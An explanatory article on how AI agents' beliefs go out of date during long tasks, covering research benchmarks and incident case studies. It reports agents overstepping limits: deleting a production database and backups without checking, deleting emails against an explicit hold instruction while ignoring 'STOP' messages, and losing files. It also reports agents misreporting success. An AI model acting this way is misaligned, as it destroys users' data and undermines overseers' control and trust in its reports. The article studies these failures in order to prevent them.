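# Keeping an AI agent's beliefs current in environments that change during long tasks

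## What does it mean for an agent's beliefs to be out of date?

An AI agent's belief is out of date, or stale, when it was true at the time the agent recorded it but no longer is. "Belief" here means anything the agent treats as true when it acts, whether in the text the model can see, in a stored memory or in a plan, and doesn't imply inner experience. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some text, picks a next step, calls a tool (a shell command, a file read, a database query), receives the result and repeats until the task is finished. Agents write software, manage inboxes and run experiments for hours without a person stepping in, while other people and programs keep editing the same files, records and permissions.

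### The loop and the snapshot

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime (the software around the model) assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the runtime executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The text the model receives at each step is its context, and every model has a maximum context length.

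Codex re-sends the entire history with each prompt and adds new material only at the end. It does this so that the provider can reuse earlier computation, which an edit to an early line would prevent. If the working directory changes halfway through a conversation, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message where it was. The text of a file that the agent read in the first hour can therefore still be in the context in the eighth, even if the file has since changed.

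An observation is the result of one tool call. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) point out in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* that observations are snapshots and "not live views of external resources". In their example, an agent maintaining an online shop reads a configuration file that sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent does not see the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent wrongly answers that the order does not qualify for free shipping.

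Their definition makes this exact. Let Cʲ be the context just before step j, consisting of the original prompt and every earlier action and observation. Suppose that at step i the agent read some resource R, and write oᵢ = readᵢ(R) for what came back. Then:

> stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cʲ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

An observation is stale at step j if it is still in the context but differs from what the agent would get by reading the same source at step j.

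Several things follow. The model cannot detect staleness by studying the observation, because the text is the same whether or not the source has changed; it needs a fresh read or a notice from outside. Staleness can also go away by itself, if a colleague undoes the change. And the test is literal. A corrected typo in a comment makes a file read stale although nothing anyone relies on has changed, and the output of a command that prints the time is stale a second later. So a stale observation is not yet an error. Liu and colleagues speak of a failure only when the agent treats the observation as current evidence and produces an output that contradicts the source. (Concord, the system they built, links observations to their sources so that the runtime can refresh or flag them.)

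*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), for example, uses "stale observation" more loosely, for anything older than a set number of turns. By the definition above, staleness depends on whether the file has changed since the agent read it, so a day-old read can be fresh and a read from one step ago can be stale.

### A release over one working day

Suppose a coding agent spends a working day preparing a software release. In hour 1 it reads that the latest commit (saved change) on the main branch, the shared code the team ships from, is commit 41. It runs the tests, they pass, and it concludes that it may publish the release. It spends the next hours on the remaining preparations. In hour 5 a colleague adds commit 42, and nobody tells the agent. In hour 8 the agent is ready to publish.

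By then the agent's context holds three kinds of statement. "Main is at commit 41" has been out of date since hour 5, because the same command would now print 42. "The tests passed on commit 41" is still true and will stay true, because it describes a past event. "The release may be published" depends on two premises, that the tests passed on commit 41 and that the team would ship commit 41, and the second is no longer true. The conclusion is now unsupported, but not necessarily false. Commit 42 might fix a spelling mistake or break the payment page, and nobody will know whether the release may still be published until somebody runs the tests again.

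### How a belief comes to mismatch the world

Commit 42 is one way a mismatch can arise. The same release could go wrong in other ways, only some of which are staleness in the strict sense.

| Mismatch | In the release | Stale in the strict sense? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside change | A colleague adds commit 42; the context still shows 41 | Yes |
| Agent's own action fails unnoticed | The server rejects the agent's new version number, and the agent carries on as if it had gone in | No, the belief was never true |
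| Conclusion outlives its premise | "May be published" survives commit 42 | The premise is; the conclusion is unsupported |
| Plan outlives its requirement | The agent sees commit 42 in hour 7 but follows the checklist it wrote for 41 | No, what it last read is current |
| Instruction lost in compaction | "Ask me before publishing" is missing from a summary written in hour 4 | No, the instruction still applies |

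An agent's beliefs go out of date most obviously when someone or something else changes its environment. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps writing database queries against a table layout it read earlier, after somebody has renamed the columns. Some of the queries fail, and others return wrong results without an error. An agent can also make its own beliefs out of date, for example by editing a file it read earlier.

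When an agent's action fails without the agent noticing, its belief that the action succeeded is false from the start. In another case from Wang, Bai and colleagues, a shell command fails for lack of permission, the agent misses the error, and it issues further commands that depend on a change that was never made. How often agents miss failures depends heavily on whether the tool reports an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models over 24 multi-step tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. The models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, are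 well behind the current best. The same weakness appears at the end of a task when an agent reports completion but the state of the environment shows otherwise, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion.

The opposite case, in which an action takes effect but the agent receives an error or a timeout, does involve staleness. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with this case. Suppose the request to publish the release times out but goes through. The agent's earlier observation that the release is not yet public is now stale, and if the agent retries without checking, it may publish twice.

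A conclusion can go out of date when a fact it depends on changes, even if no record in memory is false. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated history in which an assistant verifies a software library and records in memory that it passed. The library passes because a component it uses passes, and the component passes because the key that signs it is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key has been revoked, without naming the component or the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks for the library to be published, and the assistant finds its old record and publishes the library. The strict definition covers that record, because it came from a verification tool that would give a different answer if run again. It does not cover a conclusion that the model reached by reasoning, such as "the release may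 be published", because there is no R to read again. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord does not revise summaries, plans or decisions that the agent drew from stale observations.

An agent's plan can also be out of date, and rereading the current records does not fix it. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planning agent that stores a plan to ship an order. A cancellation then changes the requirement but not the plan. A second agent loads the latest version of both and ships the order anyway. For a pending action a and each input x on which it depends, the paper compares three versions of x: Fₐ(x), the version the plan was based on; Cₐ(x), the version the acting agent now holds; and H(x), the version the record's owner now has. The action is "observation-current" if Cₐ(x) = H(x) for every input and "derivation-current" if Fₐ(x) = H(x) for every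 input.

Neither property implies the other. If the release agent rechecks the branch in hour 7 but continues with its old checklist, C and H are both 42 while F is still 41. Conversely, an agent could inherit a plan that a colleague's agent made from commit 42 while its own notes still list 41. A plan can't be true or false, so calling one stale stretches the word, but the wider use is worthwhile because a runtime that kept every observation fresh would still let the order ship under an outdated plan.

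In the last row of the table, nothing in the world has changed, but the agent no longer has any belief about a rule that still applies. This can happen through compaction, in which a runtime replaces older text with a summary, usually written by the model itself, when the context nears its limit. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The test used only two programs, so the exact rates may not carry over, but the mechanism is general. An agent can re-read its files from disk, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the context. In records of real coding sessions, the same researchers found that compaction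 dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) includes a case in which the summary omits a user's constraint and the agent then deletes ten emails without approval.

### What staleness is not

Some stored beliefs were wrong from the start rather than out of date. *MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes entries that a memory system invented, such as a job the user never mentioned, from entries that stretch a loosely related remark into a medical diagnosis. In logic, Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) calls a change to the knowledge base an "update" when the world has changed and a "revision" when new information arrives about a world that has not, and argues that the two need different rules. In the release example, if main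 moved from 41 to 42, the agent's hour-1 reading was correct at the time, and the test results still apply to commit 41. If the agent read the wrong branch in hour 1, the tests never covered the release, and everything it built on them is suspect.

An agent may also fail to find a fact that its memory holds. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), the store records that a woman writes to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown, but the search returns a vaguer note about "certain visits", and the model answers "maybe" when the correct answer is no. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, distinguishes this kind of miss, where the search returns the wrong fact, from a stale result, where it returns an outdated value of the right fact. On 468 questions about real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for, a standard similarity search ranked a stale version first 53.0% of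 the time and a wrong fact first only 0.6% of the time. Murshed chose facts with several recorded values, so the ratio may not hold for memories in which most entries never change. An agent can also ignore an update that the search did return, which Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, treat as a separate problem from missing the update.

An agent can also hold outdated beliefs from the model's training, which stops at some date. The release agent might believe that a library's newest version is 3.1 when a newer one has been released. That belief is out of date in the ordinary sense, but it has no entry in the context and no recorded source or time, so the runtime has nothing to mark or replace. It was also already wrong when the run began, unlike beliefs that become outdated during the run.

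### Why longer runs make it worse

An agent's beliefs are more likely to go out of date during a longer run, partly because sources have more time to change, at rates that depend on the source. The agent also makes more edits of its own, and each edit can make something it read earlier out of date.

The context also gets harder to interpret. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Memory* that a long context mixes evidence about past states of the world with judgments the agent made along the way, so it becomes difficult to tell which facts still hold and which inferences still have support. The agent needs what decision theory calls a belief state, b(s) = P(s | h), which is the probability that the world is now in state s given the whole history h of actions and observations. The agent loop supplies h, and the model has to infer the current state from it at every step.

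Compaction then removes detail from the history. When Salle and colleagues set the limit at 160,000 tokens (word fragments), the GPT models in their tests compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. If a summary kept "tests pass, ready to publish" but dropped the commit number, the release agent would have a conclusion but no record of what to check it against.

Wang, Bai and colleagues found that as tasks grew longer, success rates dropped sharply and planning errors and forgetting made up a larger share of failures. Their plotted results come from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which current models have long surpassed. They also lengthened the tasks by adding subtasks, not by letting more of the environment change, so the result is better evidence about forgetting and compounding mistakes than about outdated beliefs.

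## How do outdated beliefs lead to harmful actions?

An outdated belief does no damage until the agent acts on it. Serious harm usually takes four steps: a premise stops being true, the agent doesn't learn of the change, it takes an action that would have been right if the premise still held, and nobody can undo the action. In the release example, a colleague adds commit 42, nobody mentions it, the agent publishes the new version, and customers install it before anyone reruns the tests.

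If any one of these conditions is missing, the harm shrinks or disappears. For example, an agent that only drafts the release announcement can be just as wrong about the main branch, but a colleague corrects the draft. The third condition also gives a rough test for incident reports, which is whether the action would have been harmless if the agent's old belief had still been true. If so, the outdated belief was the problem, but if the action would have been reckless anyway, fresher information would not have prevented it.

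### The DataTalks.Club database

The loss of the DataTalks.Club database on February 26, 2026 is the closest fit among the well-documented incidents. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from DataTalks.Club's online data courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. That evening, he was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud, AWS, with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

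The agent used Terraform, a program that creates servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists what it has created. The command "terraform apply" builds whatever is in the description but missing from the state file, and "terraform destroy" deletes everything the state file lists. Grigorev had put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent advised him to keep them apart.

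1. Around 10 p.m. the agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on his old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and started building it all again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked why it was so long, and cancelled the command. By then some duplicates existed.
3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with Amazon's own command-line tool and delete only those. The agent reported that it had found them and was deleting them.
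4. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder, with the older state file in it, from the old computer. He pointed the agent to this archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old.
5. The agent unpacked the archive, and the older state file replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
6. The agent said that it could not finish the deletion the way it had been going and would run "terraform destroy", which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that this looked logical and did not stop it.
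7. Around 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the course platform.

The plan in step 6 would have been reasonable before step 5. The current state file came from that evening's interrupted run, so it should have listed the duplicates and little else. After step 5, it listed the live platform. The agent's own action had made the premise "Terraform's list contains only tonight's duplicates" outdated, but the command that relied on it had not changed.

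In the loss recorded as *Incident 1424* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, the belief about which state file Terraform would use was outdated. The entry attributes the loss partly to an "outdated" state file, but that file, though older, still described the live platform well, which is why deleting everything listed in it did so much damage.

It is less certain that the agent held that belief, because Grigorev quotes only a few of its messages and it may never have considered which file was in place. Grigorev did hold it, and writes that when the command finished he still thought they were removing only the new resources. He was the only person who could have stopped the command, but he was judging the agent's reasoning from this outdated belief, and the reasoning was sound if the belief was true. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire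 database*, traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. The problem did start there, but Grigorev had caught that mistake by step 2, and the change that led to the loss happened during the repair.

The fourth condition, that nobody can undo the action, nearly held too. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for a typed "yes", but the timeline on alexeyondata mentions automatic approval. Grigorev then looked for the nightly backups and found that the same command had deleted them with the database. He had assumed they would survive and had never fully tested a restore. He paid for a higher tier of support, and Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table of course answers. Grigorev now keeps the state file in shared storage and runs destructive commands himself.

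The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 looks similar but fails the test for an outdated belief. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The hosting company needed two days to recover the data. When the founder, Jeremy Crane, asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. If this one is right, the agent had no earlier reading that could have gone out of date, so a runtime that flagged changed files and records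 would have had nothing to flag.

### A folder that never existed

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new one. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells the sequence from the session's transcript. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files, one after another, to a folder that did not exist. It then listed the old folder, saw no files there and declared this stage of the work complete.

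The agent's belief that the folder existed was false from the start rather than outdated, but it led to harm in the same way an outdated belief would. Moving the files would have been harmless if the folder had existed. Because it didn't, the files were lost and nobody could recover them.

The agent checked its work by looking at the source folder, but that folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived safely or been lost. Listing the destination would have shown which had happened. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta's own analysis traced the failure to one step earlier, when the agent did not run a "read-after-write" check to confirm that the new folder existed.

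It is less clear how the files disappeared. According to Gupta, the Windows "move" command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before. He wrote the analysis with the help of AI and said that he knew little about the Windows command line. In the Hacker News discussion, one reader objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file behind, but the command output showed none. The agent's account, that the folder creation "likely failed silently", was also a guess. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that Gupta has since deleted a post about the incident.

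The agent still held its false belief when Gupta asked it to reverse the operation, so it looked for the lost files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly argues that an agent with a wrong picture of the world is a poor choice to repair the harm, because it would rely on the same picture for the repair. He wants backups, logs and other means of recovery that do not depend on the agent. The DataTalks.Club case supports his argument, since the agent there did the worst damage while cleaning up an earlier mistake.

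### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, sorted her email with OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer. In February 2026 she asked it to look through a second inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the resulting summary left out her instruction.

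This failure came from a lost instruction rather than an outdated belief. A screenshot of the session shows a command to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a "keep list", so the agent had apparently retained the sorting task but lost the restriction on it. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in coding sessions.

Compaction, which summarizes the earlier conversation, does not explain why the agent also ignored new messages. Over about three minutes, Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands kept coming, and Yue had to run to the computer and kill the processes. The runtime may have held the messages back until the current series of commands had finished, but this is speculation.

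She was not sure of the cause either. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told a commenter that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand but might have missed one. She also said that the same workflow had run well for weeks on a "toy inbox". If compaction was the trigger, those weeks were little evidence that the workflow would be safe on a larger inbox, because a small one would not have filled the context.

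The size of the loss is uncertain too. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt. The commands in the screenshot refer to the trash, and people can normally restore mail from there for a while.

### What incidents leave open

These cases became public because they were dramatic and the people involved chose to write about them. An agent that quotes an old price and costs a shop $40 does not make the news, and neither does an agent that rereads the file just in time. The incidents therefore show that outdated beliefs can lead to harmful actions, but not how often this happens in deployment or what share of agent failures it explains. Measuring those rates requires data from ordinary sessions, such as the real coding sessions in the StateWise audit.

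The causes are also hard to separate. Grigorev might have lost nothing if he had kept the two projects apart, switched on deletion protection or turned off automatic approval, and none of these precautions concerns stale beliefs. Inside a large company, people may not agree on whether AI was involved. Nolan reports that internal Amazon documents first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents and that somebody later removed the reference. Amazon says publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

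### A controlled test on thin ice

An experiment can hold other causes of harmful actions fixed. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built SpatialSTALE, a version of the simple game FrozenLake. The agent has to cross an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Frozen cells are safe, but stepping into a hole kills the agent and ends the game. The agent's memory contains one written claim about each of the 64 cells, for example that (2,5) is frozen ice and safe to walk on. After recording these claims, the program turns some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal. In the main setting, the changes come in clusters and make about nine of the 64 claims outdated.

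At every step the agent also sees the entire current grid. This deliberately removes the second link of the chain, since the agent has the correct information in its context, next to a confidently worded claim that contradicts it. Sun and Zhang compared four ways of handling the memory. The agent got either no memory, all 64 claims unchanged, the claims that passed a single self-check of the whole memory against the current grid, or the claims that passed a filter called OMCD, which makes the same comparison ten claims at a time. The table gives the share of games that ended in death in the main setting, and each figure is based on 250 games.

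| Model | No memory | Unfiltered memory | One self-check | Filter (OMCD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with stale memory as with no memory, and it reached the goal half as often (14.4% of games against 28.8%). Its fatal games lasted 8.5 steps on average with unfiltered memory and 12.7 without memory, which suggests that it was walking quickly into holes that its memory listed as ice. In one game, the memory listed (5,4) as safe, and GPT-4o stepped into the new hole there on its ninth move. When the filter removed that entry, GPT-4o went around the hole and reached the goal in 26 moves. With no memory, it wandered until it hit the 50-step limit.

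GPT-4o is an old model, and the gap was much smaller for Qwen3.6. But skill at the game did not by itself protect an agent. GLM-5.1 almost never died without memory, yet it died in more than a fifth of games with stale memory, so poor navigation cannot explain the difference. Sun and Zhang also tested two other settings, one with fewer, scattered changes and one in which cells changed during the game. Across the four models and three settings, unfiltered memory raised the death rate in 11 of 12 combinations. The exception was GLM-5.1 when cells changed during the game.

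These results don't mean that agents are safer without memory, because the agent in this game can always see everything. Memory therefore adds no information and can mislead the agent when it is wrong. The agent on Grigorev's laptop could not see all of his infrastructure at each step. The game's exact death rates don't transfer to such settings, where they could overstate or understate the risk.

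Better detection of stale claims would not have helped GPT-4o much further. When Sun and Zhang replaced the filter's judgments with perfect labels, its success rate changed by at most two percentage points in any setting, not a significant difference. They conclude that the remaining problem is how the model chooses its moves. That seems right, since GPT-4o walked into visible holes in 28.0% of games even with no memory to mislead it (first column of the table), and filtering brought the rate back to about that level.

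Their other argument is weaker. In the main setting, every death on a changed cell after filtering came from a run in which detection had an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of stale claims caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. They infer from these scores that the filter had removed the relevant claim and the agent stepped into the hole anyway. But a run can score above 0.9 and still miss one claim, which is enough to lead the agent into a hole. In their appendix, they attribute some of the deaths to missed claims.

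The filter also needs a model that can tell which claims are stale, and how well the models did this depended heavily on the grid's format. With text grids, all four models in the table averaged above 0.88. With images of the same grids, Qwen3.6 still scored 0.887, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.134, GPT-4o's fell by 0.598, and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067. Qwen3.6's score shows that the images were readable. When agents navigated from images in a small trial of 30 games per setting, filtering brought no consistent benefit.

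GLM-5.1 seems to have hardly used the image. It flagged 4.5% of the "safe" claims about cells that had become holes and 5.0% of the "safe" claims that were still correct. Claude flagged 92.5% and 1.4%, respectively. GLM-5.1's written reasons described light blue ice where the image showed a dark hole. It also reported full confidence in all 6,400 of its judgments, so discarding its less confident answers would not have removed any errors.

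## Do agents notice changes that happen while they work?

The agents in Sun and Zhang's ice game saw the whole current grid at every step, so they never had to find out that a cell had changed. Most working agents learn of a change only if they look again, receive a message or run into an error. In 2026 tests where the environment changed during a task, even the best agents completed about half of the tasks or fewer, but missed changes explain only some of these failures.

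Most agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) cannot show whether agents notice changes that happen while they work. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes these benchmarks as "synchronous and agent-driven", meaning that nothing in the test environment changes unless the agent changes it, however long the model takes to reply. If the release example were a test of this kind, commit 42 would never arrive. Rechecking the main branch before publishing would only use up extra steps. An agent that read the branch in hour 1 and never looked again would get full marks, so a high score is no evidence that an agent would have noticed the commit.

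### Events on a running clock

Gaia2, which Froger and colleagues built at Meta and published in February 2026, puts the agent in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. It has 1,120 scenarios, in which events happen at set times or a set time after another event. In one, the user is going to view a property with a friend and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. In another, the agent has to ask the user's colleagues who should order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates its reply.

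A program scores each run by comparing every write (an action that changes something, such as sending a message or moving an appointment) with a reference sequence. The writes must have the right content and order, and sometimes must fall within a time window. The number of writes must match too, so an agent that saves an outdated appointment and corrects it later should fail, even though the calendar ends up right. The program doesn't score reads, so an agent loses only time by rechecking. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the program agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging the runs by itself.

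GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42.1%, at its highest reasoning setting. Newer models have long since overtaken this 2025 model, but its results at different settings are still informative.

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Execution (no outside changes needed) | Adaptability (respond to a change) | Time (act by a deadline) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
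| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 respond to changes but made it miss deadlines. At the high reasoning setting, its success rate on the Time tasks rose from 0.0% to 34.4% when its thinking time was not counted, so it could do about a third of these tasks but did them too late. An agent with a whole day for its task has fewer deadlines to miss, but if it reasons for ten minutes between checking a fact and acting on it, the fact may change in that time.

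The low scores do not seem to come from faulty delivery of the events. *SCLATE* (2026) describes a rerun of 50 Gaia2 scenarios in which every event arrived within two seconds of its scheduled time.

However, Gaia2 is a weaker test of noticing than it seems. Before each call to the model, the runtime adds notifications to the context, which by default cover all high-priority events. When Kaida replies, the agent is probably notified without opening the inbox. If so, the Adaptability score mostly reflects whether the agent responds correctly to news it has already received. *EnvOS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, separates a change in an application from the information the model receives about it, and compares matched tasks that differ in what they disclose. This seems a better design for testing noticing, because a colleague's commit and a message about that commit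 are different events.

### Changes that break the plan

Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, focus on whether an agent can abandon a plan that no longer works. Their benchmark, published in May 2026, has 227 tasks, each with a trigger φ that consists of a condition and an effect. If s is the state of the environment and x is the current time and place, then:

> if c_φ(s, x) = 1, the environment changes from s to e_φ(s)

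In one task, the agent has to send a batch of insulin to a clinic. It creates the shipment, looks up the clinic's opening hours, assigns a refrigerated vehicle, plans the route and dispatches the vehicle. Once the vehicle is on its way, the task triggers an emergency order that shortens the clinic's hours, so the insulin has to arrive by 10:00. The agent can see the new hours by looking them up again, and a simulated user knows about the emergency order but mentions it only if asked. To recover, the agent has to cancel the delivery, create a new shipment, assign a faster vehicle and send it by a direct route.

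Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks (35.4%), followed by GPT-5.4 (34.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (33.2%). Opus completed 41.8% of the easy tasks, which need at most one corrective action, and 23.7% of the hard ones, in which one problem can cause others. On 52.2% of the impossible tasks, it recognized that no solution remained and told the user. In a separate test, the best model solved fewer than half of the tasks even with eight attempts at each.

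These figures don't mean that the agents missed two thirds of the changes, because an agent could also notice a change and then handle it badly. Hui and colleagues also built a version without triggers, and all four models they compared did better on it. But removing the trigger also removes the work of making a new plan, so the gap doesn't measure noticing alone. The failed runs contain both kinds of mistake. Some agents kept retrying a route after it had closed. Others saw that something was wrong but misread it, for example by treating a regulatory ban as a technical fault. Still others moved resources to where they were needed but didn't check that there were enough.

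The agents also had more help noticing changes than the release agent would get. STT-Arena includes only tasks in which the change defeats the original plan, for instance by making a tool return an error. An agent can run into that error without rechecking anything. The release agent would get no such warning after commit 42, because the publish command works whether or not anyone has tested the latest code. Since Kraishan's agents caught explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values, STT-Arena may overstate how well agents notice silent changes.

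Agents did fairly well when a time window expired or when cars moved away from the area where the user wanted one. They did much worse when a failure spread, such as when an outage at a central hub disrupted the stock of regional warehouses. This is probably because the agent has to work out which parts of its plan depended on the hub, and no tool result lists them.

Training can improve these habits. The researchers edited example runs so that the agent diagnosed a failure before retrying, checked the current state again and verified the final result. Training on 2,212 of these runs, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the score of a small model with 4 billion parameters from 10.6% to 27.2%. However, about 43% of that gain came from the impossible tasks, which are only 13% of the benchmark. On the hard tasks, the model's score rose from 2.8% to 14.1%, so it learned more about recognizing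 impossible tasks than about finding another way to complete possible ones. The same process generated both the training and test tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

### Do agents keep checking?

Success rates can't show whether an agent looked at its surroundings again. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) recorded what agents did at each step of a grid game. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5-by-5 area around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Every 25 steps the conditions can change, which affects how reliably the agent moves and how much energy it uses. Every 50 steps the game can move it to another cell, and at step 100 its abilities change. Hazards also spread. The agent can use energy to scan a wider area or to reveal hidden cells.

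The stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then almost stopped, although the game kept changing. This resembles an agent that reads the repository carefully in the first hour and relies on that reading for the rest of the day. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the agent sees its immediate surroundings at every step without scanning, and it can read in the log that conditions have shifted. A scan would reveal new hazards farther away, but the agent can learn only from failed moves that movement has become less reliable. Scanning and measuring less to save energy may also have been sensible at times.

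GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on a 6-by-6 grid and 26% on a 10-by-10 grid. Its wins took an average of 35 steps on the small grid and 85 on the large one, so conditions typically changed once during a win on the small grid and three times on the large one. Larger grids are also harder to cross, so the changes don't explain the whole drop. The ranking of the models varied with grid size, but with only 50 games per size, a difference of ten percentage points could be chance.

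### Missing a change or discarding good work

An agent that started over after every message would never miss a change, but it would be slow and could do harm by placing an order or sending an email twice. If it ignored messages instead, it would waste no work but would publish untested code. A good agent has to avoid both errors, but a test that penalizes only missed changes will reward an agent that overreacts.

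*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, October 2026) measures both. It has 200 tasks in which a main agent hands parts of the work to subagents (other agents running at the same time) and keeps working while it waits. In one software repair task, subagent A reports that the tests pass. Subagent B then changes the code during a cleanup, so A's report no longer covers the current version, just as the hour-1 tests did not cover commit 42. The main agent gets no message about this. It should adapt its patch to the new code and rerun the affected tests, but leave subagent C's server setup as it is.

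Subagents finish at unpredictable times, which would make runs hard to compare. A controller therefore holds each result until the task reaches a planned state, such as when the main agent has seen A's report. It then passes the result to the main agent without instructions on how to respond.

For each such event, the researchers wrote a contract that the agents never see. It lists what the agent must change (C), which valid work it must preserve (R), what it must not do (F) and what it must verify again (V), along with the outcome the run should reach (O). Each part gets a score from 0 to 1. The process score P is the average over whichever of C, R, F and V apply, and Q is the score for the outcome. With one event per task, the score for a run is:

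> DRS = 100 × (P + Q) / 2

In one run scored with the Dynamic Replanning Score (DRS), GPT-5.6 Terra received late requirements for a research proposal. It added them (C = 1) and kept the original goals (R = 1), but never properly checked the revision (V = 0). The contract had no forbidden changes, so P was based on these three scores and came to 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements (Q = 1), so a test of the outcome alone would have missed the lack of a proper check. Together, P and Q give a DRS of 83.3.

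Of the nine agents, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, 19.2. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 39.7. The nine agents include the newest models in any test discussed here, though stronger models now exist. Programs written to give the right response to each event scored between 96.4 and 98.8, so the contracts can be met. The nine agents' average score varied widely across the eight kinds of event.

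| Event | Example | Average DRS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late but authoritative result | Invoice details arrive after the agent has checked its summary table | 29.1 |
| Outdated result | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 |
| Conflicting results | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a slow database | 31.2 |
| Repeated message | A completion notice arrives again after the agent has used the work | 8.6 |
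| Partial result | Single columns arrive before the complete merged table | 21.3 |
| Subagent failure | A delivery subagent declines its part of an order | 12.2 |
| Wider scope | Audio for a slideshow arrives after the agent has planned to add it to one slide | 57.5 |
| Delayed result | A key diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run | 60.7 |

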